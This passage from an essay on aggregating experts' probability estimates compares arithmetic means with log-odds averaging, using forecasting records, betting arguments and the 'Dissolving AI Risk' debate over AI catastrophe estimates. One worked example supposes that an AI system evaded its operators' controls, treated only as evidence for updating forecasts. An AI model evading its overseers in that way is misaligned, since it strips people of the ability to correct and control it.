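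Translating a log-odds average into the weights of an arithmetic mean is a useful check. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics estimated 0.12% and the worried forecasters estimated 20%, for a log-odds average of 1.7%. A weighted arithmetic mean gives the same result if the worried group gets about 8% of the weight. If that group had said 40%, its implied weight would have been less than 7%. An analyst who uses the log-odds average should be able to explain why the worried group deserves so little weight, and why it would deserve even less if it were more worried.

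The condition is also open to doubt. Pettigrew warns that a group can't preserve everything its members agree on. In one example, three climate scientists give probabilities of 20%, 40% and 50% that the sea will rise by more than 20 cm between 2016 and 2030. All three agree that the probability isn't 21%, but 21% would be a reasonable group estimate. He relies only on the narrower principle that a group should respect its members' shared preferences between two options.

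Even respecting what all the experts agree on can be a mistake when they know different things. Pettigrew describes two historians in separate archives who each find one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Neither knows what the other found, so both still think the theory is unlikely. A summary of their opinions should give the theory a low probability, while a summary of their combined knowledge should give it a high one. Pettigrew defends the weighted arithmetic mean only for summaries of opinion. A government deciding whether to fund AI safety would rather have a summary of what the experts know.

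Ana and Ben could be in the same position as the historians. Suppose Ana has studied misuse for years and knows little about loss of control, while the opposite is true of Ben. It might then be sensible to take the 9% for misuse from Ana and the 9% for loss of control from Ben. The total would be 18%, although both said 10%, and a programme that breaks even at 15% would pass against the advice of both. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this kind of agreement, which arises only because people have different private information. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call it "complementary ignorance".

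Hill (2023) responds by weakening the condition so that a group must respect only agreement that comes from compromise. The resulting rules take account of how confident people are, and can allow for one person knowing more about some questions than others. The weighted arithmetic mean is a special case. These rules seem to fit AI risk better, because few people are experts on every route to catastrophe. But they don't support the log-space result for Ana and Ben, which lowers the total from 10% to 6.25%. If each is the better judge of one route, the total should rise above 10%.

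### A policy that nobody ranks first

The theorem compares two options at a time, and a choice among three can turn out differently. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, describe a patient who may have an allergy. One treatment works only if the patient is allergic, and another works only if the patient is not. A third plan uses the treatment for allergic patients if it is sunny and the other treatment if it is cloudy. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, with 0.01 subtracted under the third plan whatever the outcome.

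Two medical experts agree that the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. One gives a 40% chance of allergy and a 20% chance of sun. The other gives 60% and 80%. The expected values are:

| | Treat as not allergic | Treat as allergic | Let the weather decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who expects cloud | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert who expects sun | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

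The arithmetic mean guarantees that if all the experts prefer A to B, a doctor who uses the pooled probabilities will too. But the doctor may still choose an option that every expert rejects. Rush Stewart gave an example in a comment on Pettigrew's betting argument, in which neither expert would choose a treatment based on the weather, but a doctor who uses the arithmetic mean would. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because each expert prefers a different treatment to the weather plan, and there is no single treatment that both prefer to it. Pettigrew agreed that his argument needed more careful wording.

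Pettigrew compared the case to the Miners Paradox, a philosophical puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and floodwater is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither drowns one. An expert who is 95% sure which shaft the miners are in would block it, expecting to save 9.5 miners. If two such experts name different shafts and seem equally reliable, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Blocking neither is clearly right, even though each expert would block a shaft.

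AI policy can have the same structure. Suppose the adversarial collaboration's two groups are choosing between doing nothing, a $1 trillion programme that removes 40% of the risk, and an $8 trillion pause that removes 90%, with $100 trillion at stake. The sceptics would do nothing. The worried group would choose the pause, expecting a net gain of $10 trillion, against $7 trillion for the programme. At the arithmetic mean of the two groups' probabilities, about 10%, the programme is best, with a net gain of $3 trillion against about $1 trillion for the pause. Someone who can't tell which group is right has good reason to choose the programme.

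The weather plan is harder to accept, because it means paying to use information that both experts call irrelevant. It makes sense only if the experts are rival hypotheses. Sunshine would then be evidence for the expert who predicted it, and because that expert also thinks an allergy more likely, the averaged probability of allergy would rise from 50% to 56%. If the average is a compromise between two opinions, the doctor doesn't have this reason to check the weather. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a group can lose money for certain if it averages its members' probabilities and still treats two events as unrelated. Log-space pooling does better in this example. Applied to the four combinations of allergy and weather, it gives each a probability of 25%, so allergy and weather remain unrelated and the weather plan, at 0.49, loses to both ordinary treatments.

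## The case for averaging log odds

A government that consults experts on AI risk wants to use their knowledge as well as summarize their opinions fairly. The arithmetic mean does this badly because it adds probabilities, while evidence multiplies odds. As a result, a panel that pools by arithmetic mean with fixed weights can mishandle new evidence, and a bookmaker can exploit this to take its money. Supporters of the log-odds average also point to forecasting records, where it has usually been more accurate than the arithmetic mean.

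### Why evidence adds in log odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. Updating on the evidence multiplies a person's odds by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds but changes their probabilities by different amounts. Evidence with a ratio of ten moves one person from 0.1% to 1% and another from 10% to 53%.

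On the log-odds scale, a fall from 1% to 0.01% takes about as much evidence as a fall from 50% to 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that logarithmic pooling takes experts' low probabilities seriously, while linear pooling does not. Suppose a machine has a fault in one of three parts. One engineer has tested the first part, gives it a 0.02% chance of containing the fault, and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A second engineer has done the same for the second part. Together, their tests nearly prove that the fault is in the third part, but the arithmetic mean of their probabilities for that part is only 49.99%. Logarithmic pooling gives 96%.

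The right answer there is even higher, 99.9%, because the engineers' evidence should be added, and log-space pooling only averages it. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general rule behind Mennen's example of two experts who start from the same probability and gather independent evidence. The rule is to multiply the experts' odds and divide once by the odds they started from, so that the shared starting point counts only once. The log-odds average is exactly right in narrower cases, for instance when both experts are repeating the same evidence, or when each has exaggerated and reported double the log odds the evidence justifies.

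The four-expert panel (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%) shows how much the experts' starting point matters. If they had gathered independent evidence from a shared starting point of 1%, the combined probability would be 0.011%. From a starting point of 0.1%, it would be 10%. The lower starting point gives the higher answer because the expert at 10% must then have found strong evidence of danger, and only the expert at 0.01% found evidence of safety. With independent evidence, the log-odds average of 0.32% is correct only if the experts also started at 0.32%.

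Averaging evidence instead of adding it still has the advantage of avoiding double counting. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who each toss the same coin 100 times. One sees 70 heads and the other 30. If they pool their probabilities for the coin's possible biases geometrically, they end up where a single person would after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion is right, but they are less confident than they should be after 200 tosses. Multiplying their probabilities would count all 200, but if they toss and pool again, it would count the first tosses a second time. AI experts read the same papers and hear one another's arguments, so double counting is a real danger.

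### Learning before and after pooling

A pooling rule has *external Bayesianity* if pooling and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling, when everybody sees the same evidence and agrees on its likelihood ratio.

Suppose the four-expert panel learns that an AI system evaded its operators' controls. All four think such an incident had a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. Each therefore multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten, and the estimates become 0.10%, 0.99%, 9.2% and 52.6%.

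| Rule, with equal weights | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 22.2% | 15.7% |
| Log-odds average | 3.2% | 3.2% |

With the arithmetic mean, a policy that breaks even at a 20% risk passes if the analyst averages the experts' probabilities before the incident and then updates the average, but fails if the analyst surveys the experts again afterwards and averages their new probabilities. Averaging log odds gives the same result either way, because adding the same amount to every expert's log odds adds that amount to the average.

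Such inconsistency can cost money. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a company board that may invest in anvils and balloons. Half the board gives anvils a two-thirds chance of success and balloons one third. The other half thinks the reverse. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent, and the board bets on the arithmetic mean of its members' probabilities.

A stockbroker offers the board a ticket for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one of the two businesses succeeds. Both halves of the board give this a probability of 5/9, so the ticket is worth about $20,560 to them and they buy it. A year later, anvils fail, so the first ticket now pays only if balloons succeed. The stockbroker offers a second ticket, for $18,000, that pays $37,000 if balloons fail. One half of the board gives that a probability of one third and the other gives it two thirds.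 The average is a half, so the ticket seems to be worth $18,500 and the board buys it. The board has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether balloons succeed or fail. If anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have sold the board a second ticket that paid if balloons succeeded, for the same price and with the same result.

Log-space pooling protects the board from a certain loss, but only by overruling a unanimous opinion. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 25%, so the first ticket is worth only $18,500 and the board refuses it, even though every member wanted it. This is the fault that the theorem about weighted arithmetic means exposed. Russell and colleagues prove that, for two people, no rule that depends only on their current probabilities can treat them equally, keep every probability they agree on, and give the same result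 whether they pool before or after learning something. They also show that any rule that meets this last condition, responds smoothly to small changes in opinion and treats all possibilities alike must be a weighted version of log-space pooling.

### Moving the weights

Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the board should not have kept equal weights after anvils failed. The members who had given that outcome a probability of two thirds predicted it better than those who had given it one third, so their weight should rise from a half to two thirds. These members also believe in balloons, so the weighted probability that balloons fail drops to 4/9. The second ticket is then worth only about $16,400, so the board turns it down and cannot be trapped, though it has still bought the first ticket, as everyone wished.

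The same correction works for the AI panel. Beforehand, the most worried expert would have given the incident a 9.5% chance and the most sceptical about 5%. Bayes' rule raises the worried expert's weight from 25% to 38% and lowers the others to between 20% and 22%. The weighted arithmetic mean of the updated estimates is 22.2%, the same as when the estimates were pooled first and then updated.

Mennen concludes that external Bayesianity is a bad property for a rule with equal weights. If experts assigned different probabilities to an event that then happened, keeping their weights equal ignores evidence about who is reliable. But if the weights are updated on that evidence, the order of pooling and updating matters for log-odds averaging too.

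The reply succeeds where the experts are rival hypotheses, as the mixture argument assumes. 

The drawback of this reply is that the pooled probability no longer depends only on what the experts currently think. The board must remember its old weights and revise them after every result. Russell and colleagues say that averaging people's starting opinions and then updating on the evidence does better than simple averaging. The stockbroker is no threat to an agency that pools once, for one decision, but an agency that takes the plain mean of a new survey every year is making the same mistake as the board.

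### The forecasting record

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from geopolitics. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used predictions of 69 events from more than 1,300 experts. Their rule averages the log odds and then *extremizes*, multiplying the average by a factor above one to push the result away from 50%. It beat several widely used alternatives. According to the researcher Jaime Sevilla, a prominent online advocate of log odds, the log-odds average without extremizing also beat the arithmetic mean and the median in the same data.

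Sevilla later compared pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both measures.

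| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Log-odds average, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |

The log-odds average beats the arithmetic mean, but the last two rows show almost no difference once both are pushed suitably away from 50%. (Sevilla chose both factors with hindsight, which improves both scores.) *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites proofs that the arithmetic mean is, on average, not extreme enough. Much of the log-odds average's lead may therefore come from its more extreme forecasts, which help when a crowd is underconfident. Weighting also mattered more than the choice of average. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, the Brier scores were 0.130 for the log-odds average and 0.138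 for the arithmetic mean, so the equally weighted log-odds average did worse than the recency-weighted arithmetic mean.

Results from tests on AI forecasters are more mixed. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports Brier scores of 0.194 for the log-odds average and 0.197 for the median, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 70 AI forecasters. It measures how often a pair's pooled forecast matched or beat the best single forecaster in the pair's group, which was never a member of the pair. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean did so for 6.2% of the 1,121 pairs and the log-odds average for 4.6%. On a looser test, coming within 5% of the best forecaster's score, the log-odds average was slightly ahead, at 33.5% to 30.8%.

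When Peng and colleagues learned the weights from past questions, the gap was much wider, at 28.1% for pooling probabilities and 7.5% for pooling log odds. This doesn't clearly show that the arithmetic mean is better, because the learned weights did not have to add up to one, so the rule could scale every forecast down if the forecasters said "yes" too often. The log-odds version could not do this, since it must give 50% whenever both forecasters say 50%.

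### From ordinary questions to very small probabilities

None of this evidence covers the range of probabilities where the choice matters most for AI. The Metaculus comparisons used forecasts limited to between 1% and 99%, and the panel's two lowest estimates fall below that range. About 36% of the questions resolved "yes". In an older experiment by David Seaver, groups of four answered trivia questions using probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the two averages did about equally well.

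Timidity also means something different for small probabilities. The log-odds average of the four-expert panel is bolder than the arithmetic mean because it is closer to zero, which helps if experts on AI catastrophe overstate small risks and hurts if they understate them. Metaculus users tended to give dramatic events too high a probability, which hints at overstatement. For a while, the best simple rule there was the geometric mean of probabilities, which lowers every forecast a little, but it lost its lead when Sevilla ran the test again. Because this pattern comes from one website and faded within a few years, it is weak evidence about forecasts of human extinction.

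### One voice at either end

Sevilla also objects that the arithmetic mean gives a single worried expert too much influence. In a panel of ten, the mean cannot fall below a tenth of the highest estimate, even if the other nine put the risk near zero. The log-odds average has the opposite weakness, as the gamble with two experts showed.

| Panel of ten | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
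| Nine say 0.1%, one says 50% | 5.1% | 0.20% |
| Nine say 10%, one says one in a billion | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Nine say 10%, one says 0% | 9.0% | 0% |

Sevilla responds to the last row by arguing that anyone who gives a zero is not taking the question seriously, so an analyst can ignore them. For less blatant outliers, Sevilla suggests replacing values below the 5th percentile with the 5th percentile, and values above the 95th with the 95th. This works for many panels, but not for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose 5th percentile was 0%. The replacement leaves the zeros in place, so averaging the log odds still gives a probability of zero.

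The analyst then has to choose a floor. If one respondent in twenty said zero, lowering the floor from 0.1% to 0.0001% cuts the pooled odds by about 29%. That is tolerable in a survey of more than a thousand people. In a panel of four where one person said zero, the same change cuts the pooled odds by more than 80%.

Trimming the highest estimates is harder to justify in a cost-benefit analysis because they can account for most of the expected loss, as severe branches can in earthquake models. An analyst who doubts a respondent's high estimate can give it less weight and defend that choice, whereas a percentile rule lowers the estimate without anyone having assessed it.

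### What a good score says about a decision

A 1989 result by the statistician Mark Schervish connects the forecasting record to spending decisions. He showed that a *proper* scoring rule, one that rewards honest forecasts, is a weighted sum of losses from simple decisions, with one decision for each possible break-even probability.

Take a policy that breaks even at probability c, and measure losses as a share of the damage the policy would prevent. A government that acts when nothing was going to happen wastes c. One that fails to act before a catastrophe loses 1 − c. Now imagine a government that faces one such policy for every value of c between 0 and 1, and acts whenever the forecast p is above c. Adding up its losses gives:

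if the event happens: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2

if it does not: ∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p² / 2

These are the Brier score divided by two, so the Brier score gives equal weight to every break-even probability from 0% to 100%. The range from the panel's log-odds average (0.32%) to its arithmetic mean (2.78%) gets about 2.5% of that weight. The log score gives equal weight to equal ranges of log odds, so break-even probabilities from 0.1% to 1% get about as much weight as those from 10% to 53%.

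A pooling rule can therefore score well overall and still do badly at the one threshold that matters for a policy. Suppose experts give the panel's four estimates for each of 100 unrelated hazards, and that such hazards in fact strike 2.78% of the time. Using the log-odds average of 0.32% instead of 2.78% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0006, a tenth of the log-odds average's lead on Metaculus. But suppose also that a programme against each hazard costs $100 billion and prevents $10 trillion of damage, so it breaks even at a probability of 1%. A government using the log-odds average would reject all 100 programmes and forgo a net gain of about $17.8 trillion. If the hazards strike only 0.32% of the time, a government using the arithmetic mean would fund all 100 and lose about $6.8 trillion, and the Brier score would again barely change.

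Counting right and wrong calls is even less useful. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the arithmetic mean and the log-odds average always fall on the same side of 50%, so a test based only on which outcome was rated more likely cannot distinguish them. The log score is a better guide for unlikely events. In the example where hazards strike 2.78% of the time, the log-odds average receives a penalty of 0.035, which is more than its entire lead on Metaculus.

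The choice of score also affects which average is guaranteed to do at least as well as its members do on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the arithmetic mean has this guarantee on the Brier score, and that the same proof doesn't cover averaging in log odds. If the catastrophe happens, the four-expert panel's members have an average Brier score of 0.947, while their arithmetic mean scores 0.945 and their log-odds average scores a worse 0.994. On the log score, both averages have the guarantee.

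A direct test would need resolved questions about rare events on which experts disagreed by factors of hundreds, scored at the policy's break-even probability. Even a hundred such questions would be informative, since a true frequency of 2.78% would produce about three events and a frequency of 0.32% would most likely produce none.

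## Pooling the evidence first and averaging the remaining uncertainty afterwards

An analyst can use different averages at different steps of a calculation. One proposal is to combine the experts' knowledge in log odds and then take an arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. The result can be well below or well above the plain arithmetic mean of the estimates, depending on how much uncertainty the analyst thinks remains.

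### Experts' reports as evidence

A decision-maker wants the probability of catastrophe given everything the experts have reported. Bayes' rule gives this probability by treating the reports as evidence, without averaging them. The likelihood ratio is the hard part, because an analyst would have to know how likely these experts were to give these numbers if catastrophe is coming and how likely if it isn't. That depends on what evidence each expert has seen and how much of it they share. Sevilla accepts this calculation as the ideal and regards averages as approximations to it.

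The philosopher Toby Ord came up with an example in which every average fails. A dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and gives one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look only at their own cards, and each privately tells you the probability that C will win. Both say 50%. A player holding the King would have said 0%, so C must have it, and the probability that C will win is 100%.

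The rule for independent evidence fails too. Before anyone looks, C has one chance in three, or odds of 1 to 2. The rule multiplies the two reported odds and divides once by the starting odds, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%. That is too low because the reports aren't independent. A's report raises the probability from 33% to 50%, and B's identical report then raises it to 100%. If A had said 0% and B 50%, the right answer would have been 0%, which is what the log-odds average gives, while the arithmetic mean gives 25%.

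So a list of probabilities doesn't determine the answer without assumptions about what the experts know. Sevilla replied that the cards create an unusual kind of dependence, and later pointed to a condition proposed by the researcher Eric Neyman that rules it out. Roughly, each extra forecast must add less information than the one before. Sevilla thinks real panels often meet this condition. AI experts who read the same papers probably meet it, but specialists who each hold half of an important argument, like the two historians in separate archives, would not.

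### Rival models and all-things-considered views

Sevilla's rule of thumb is to use the arithmetic mean for "hedgehogs", experts who each reason from one of several mutually exclusive models. For "foxes", who have already weighed the competing models and one another's arguments, the rule is to average the log-odds. Sevilla admitted that the argument for using log-odds with foxes was weak, and offered that part of the rule as a best guess.

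The first half is sound, for the reason the mixture argument gives. But an analyst would have to ask the experts how they reached their estimates, because the numbers alone don't show who is a hedgehog. In the four-expert panel (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%), the expert at 10% may just assume that advanced AI will seek power, or may have considered that assumption and a dozen others.

Suppose all four are foxes, and the analyst pools their estimates to 0.32%. Four careful people who have heard the same arguments still differ by a factor of a thousand, so it would be strange to be confident that 0.32% is right. The rule of thumb doesn't cover how to handle this remaining uncertainty.

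### Four steps from reports to a decision

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation at the time, proposed a procedure that does:

1. Pool the experts' raw estimates in log odds.
2. Form a distribution around the result, to represent how far off it might be.
3. Take the arithmetic mean of that distribution.
4. Act on the mean.

In his example, three forecasters give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10. Averaging their log-odds gives 1 to 100, or about 1%. He then supposes that the decision-maker's belief is centred there, with a standard deviation of a factor of 6.5 in either direction, and calculates its arithmetic mean as about 1.4%. A bet that wins $98.80 if the event happens and loses $1.20 otherwise breaks even at 1.2%, so someone who completed all four steps would take a bet they would have declined after the first.

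The 1.4% doesn't follow from the spread he states. If the log odds are normally distributed around odds of 1 to 100, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by 6.5, the mean probability is about 3.9%. To get a mean of 1.4%, that factor would have to be only about 2.4. The correction doesn't change his verdict on the bet, but it would change the verdict on a programme that breaks even at 3%, which would pass at 3.9% but not at 1.4%. The corrected figure is also higher than the 3.4% arithmetic mean of the three forecasts, although he presented the procedure as a way to get something lower.

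He adds that the effect compounds when a catastrophe requires several uncertain things to happen. If two independent factors each had this distribution, the mean of their product would be about twice the product of their centres using his figure, and about 15 times using the corrected figure.

### How much uncertainty is left?

For the four-expert panel, the first step gives log odds of −5.73, or a probability of 0.32%. The second step needs a standard deviation, and the panel's estimates suggest two candidates.

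The analyst might assume that each expert's log odds equal the right value plus an independent random error, in which case the errors partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. The four estimates have a standard deviation of 3.01 in log odds. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 1.51 for their average, so the pooled odds could easily be off by a factor of 4.5. Averaging the probability over this remaining uncertainty gives 0.94%.

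Alternatively, the analyst might think that the experts' disagreement shows how uncertain the field is, and that averaging their estimates doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The standard deviation then stays at 3.01, a factor of about 20 in either direction, and the mean is 5.15%.

For the programme that costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of a $100 trillion risk:

| Treatment of the panel | Probability used | Net benefit |
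|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average, no further uncertainty | 0.32% | −$68 billion |
| Spread treated as error in the pooled centre | 0.94% | −$6 billion |
| Plain arithmetic mean | 2.78% | +$178 billion |
| Spread treated as the full remaining uncertainty | 5.15% | +$415 billion |

This procedure starts from the lower average but can finish above the higher one, because the normal distribution extends past the outermost experts on both sides. The arithmetic mean uses only the four probabilities the experts gave, the highest of which is 10%. The normal distribution gives a 12% chance that the right figure is above 10%, and a 3% chance that it is above 50%. The lower tail can't offset the upper one, because lowering a probability from 0.01% to 0.0001% hardly changes the mean. About four fifths of the 5.15% comes from values above 10%, which no expert gave.

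An analyst could reasonably object to those values, since nobody on the panel defended a risk of 50% and the normal curve is used mainly for convenience. But stopping the curve at 10% would also be arbitrary, because a fifth expert might well have said 20%.

The lower figure is no more reliable. With only four estimates, the standard deviation is very uncertain, so statisticians usually replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails. That raises the mean from 0.94% to nearly 3%, enough for the programme to pass. A hundred experts with the same spread would remove most of this problem. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would fall to 0.30 and the mean to 0.34%. But if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, adding experts would not reduce the resulting error.

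The case for a low number therefore depends on how independent the experts' errors are. Under the normal distribution, the programme passes if the pooled odds could be off by a factor of more than about 4.7. Whether they could be off by that much is a judgement about the state of the field, which the analyst has to make whichever average they use.

The third step also weakens one of the reasons for the first, the log-odds average's record in forecasting tests. Taking a further mean makes sense only if 0.32% is the middle of the decision-maker's distribution. If it were already the probability of catastrophe given the reports, it would be the decision-maker's credence, and there would be nothing left to average. But in those tests, researchers scored the log-odds average as a finished probability, and it did better still when they moved it further from 50%, whereas the third step moves it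 towards 50%. A supporter of the procedure can plausibly reply that ordinary forecasting questions leave much less shared uncertainty than AI catastrophe does, but then the record on those questions is weak support for the procedure.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), an essay by Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, led to a public debate about the two averages. It estimated the probability that out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can) would cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that someone invents AGI. The headline figure was 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the same simulation was 9.65%.

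Bates started from a 2021 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold. For example, safe systems must be harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and misaligned AI must disempower nearly all of humanity. Bates asked readers of three online forums for the probability of each step given the ones before it, and 42 people replied. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the six answers.

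Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when plausible estimates suggest there should be many. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, a single low estimate greatly reduces the result. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% come to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while roughly one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that "means are misleading".

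Critics answered that the Fermi paradox is a different kind of problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The expected number is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of seeing nobody, so the mean is misleading about what we should see. With catastrophe, the quantity we want to estimate is itself a probability. If the coin decides between a 3% risk and a 33% risk, the overall risk is the mean, 18%.

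One commenter pointed out that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of Bates's artificial forecasts. If those forecasts represent worlds we might be in, they alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%. Rheingans-Yoo likewise argued that anyone betting on the results should use 9.65%, which was in line with the probabilities the contest's sponsor had started from. He was speaking for himself and had no part in the judging.

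Bates only weakly preferred the log-odds average and conceded that there might be no principled reason for doing so. The artificial forecasts could be treated as opinions, for which the log-odds average might be suitable, or as possible outcomes, which call for the arithmetic mean. I think the essay's language settles the question in favor of the arithmetic mean, because it refers throughout to worlds we might live in.

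The argument resumed when Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that the essay had won a third prize of $25,000, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman said the headline should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders first called the geometric averaging something like a sleight of hand, then partly withdrew this after rereading the essay and seeing that it averaged the odds from a survey. Sevilla thought a bigger fault than the choice of average was that the simulation treats a person's answers to the six questions as unrelated. Sevilla would have multiplied each respondent's answers first and then taken the log-odds average of the products.

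In the earlier example, one respondent gives each of the six steps 10%, for a total of one in a million, and another gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. The arithmetic mean of the totals is 47%. If a simulation instead picks each step at random from one respondent or the other, the mean drops to 2.6%, because most of the artificial forecasts combine several pessimistic answers with several optimistic ones, as neither respondent does. Grossi (2025) similarly points out in *What are the odds?* that in models where catastrophe requires several layers of protection to fail, relationships between the layers make the probability higher than it first appears. Two layers that each fail half the time will both fail 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always fail together.

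In Bates's data, though, the choice of average mattered much more than the mixing. Bates calculated the figures for respondents' own totals in reply to a commenter:

| | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from random respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the result by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, so Sevilla's correction would have raised the headline estimate only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Switching from the log-odds average to the arithmetic mean raises the result by a factor of six or more.

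The log-odds average was also less stable. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question. It also depended heavily on the order of the calculation. Averaging the log odds for each step first and then multiplying the six results gives 18.7%, more than ten times the original 1.6%, from the same 42 people's answers. The order makes almost no difference to the arithmetic mean in this simulation, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means. Multiplying the six separate means gives 9.74%, and the small gap between this and the simulated mean comes from random variation.

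None of these figures is a good estimate of the risk, because the respondents were volunteers from forums where AI risk is a common worry. Bates cared more about the shape of the distribution than about any average. A funder who knew the risk was low could treat AI much as governments treat natural pandemics, while one who knew it was high might give up much of AI's economic benefits to reduce it. A plan designed for a 10% risk might suit neither world, so Bates wanted more money spent on finding out which one we are in. Rheingans-Yoo agreed that a single probability is sometimes not enough, but added that the distribution helps only if the analyst knows whether a policy can change the factors that separate the safe worlds from the dangerous ones.

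## When the benefit of acting is not proportional to the probability

The calculations so far assume that the $100 billion programme removes a tenth of the risk whichever expert is right, which makes its benefit proportional to the probability of catastrophe. But experts who disagree about the size of a risk often disagree about what would reduce it. The benefit may also not be proportional to the probability when a risk recurs every year or a decision can wait until people know more. In these cases, a decision-maker who treats the experts as rival hypotheses should still take an arithmetic mean, but of something other than the probability.

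### Worried experts with little hope

Suppose the four experts are also asked what share of the risk the programme would remove, and the most worried expert is the least hopeful:

| Catastrophe probability | Share removed | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.005 | −$95 billion |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.03 | −$70 billion |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | $0 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 | $0 |
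| Average of the four results | – | 0.059 | −$41 billion |
| 2.78% (mean) | 22.75% (mean) | 0.63 | +$532 billion |

The last row multiplies the average probability by the average share removed. It overstates the risk reduction nearly eleven times, and it approves a programme that no expert expects to gain anything. An analyst can therefore use arithmetic means throughout and still overrule a unanimous panel. The error is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

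average of (r × p) = (average r) × (average p) + covariance of r and p

Here the covariance is −0.57 percentage points. If the four shares were reversed, so that the most worried expert was also the most hopeful, the average risk reduction would be 1.33 points, about twice the product of the two averages. Replacing the mean probability with the log-odds average of 0.32% gives 0.074 points. This is close to the right answer in the table, but only by luck, because this method gives the same result when the shares are reversed.

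There are reasons to expect a negative correlation for AI. *Different senses of alignment by default*, an essay on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, points out that modest measures will fail if success takes heroic effort, while aggressive regulation is unnecessary if market forces solve the problem anyway. It calls the scenarios where choices matter most "affectable worlds". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, without estimating how likely each is. A moderate programme does most of its good in the intermediate scenario, so an analyst needs the probability of that scenario as well as the total risk.

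The essay *Success without dignity* argues that effort is worth most when things could go many different ways, and that we are not stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve". On this S-shaped curve, a given amount of work always shifts the log odds of success by the same amount, which changes the probability most near 50%. A programme that cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth removes 0.10 percentage points of risk if the probability is 1%, 2.6 points if it is 50%, and 0.11 points if it is 99%. If two experts give 1% and 99%, an analyst who uses their mean of 50% will overstate the average benefit by a factor of about 25. When all the estimates are below 10%, the benefit is almost proportional to the probability, so using the mean causes little error.

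Surveys can avoid the covariance error by asking each expert for the probability with and without the policy. Saeri and colleagues did roughly this with their two scenarios. If the same people answer both questions, the difference between the two means equals the mean of the individual risk reductions. Medians and log-odds averages don't have this property.

### Three ways to get a 10% risk

Even when everyone agrees on the total risk, the benefit of a policy can depend on where the risk comes from. In Rheingans-Yoo's urn example, described earlier, a person gets one of two urns and draws one ball, and the overall chance of a dangerous ball is always 10%.

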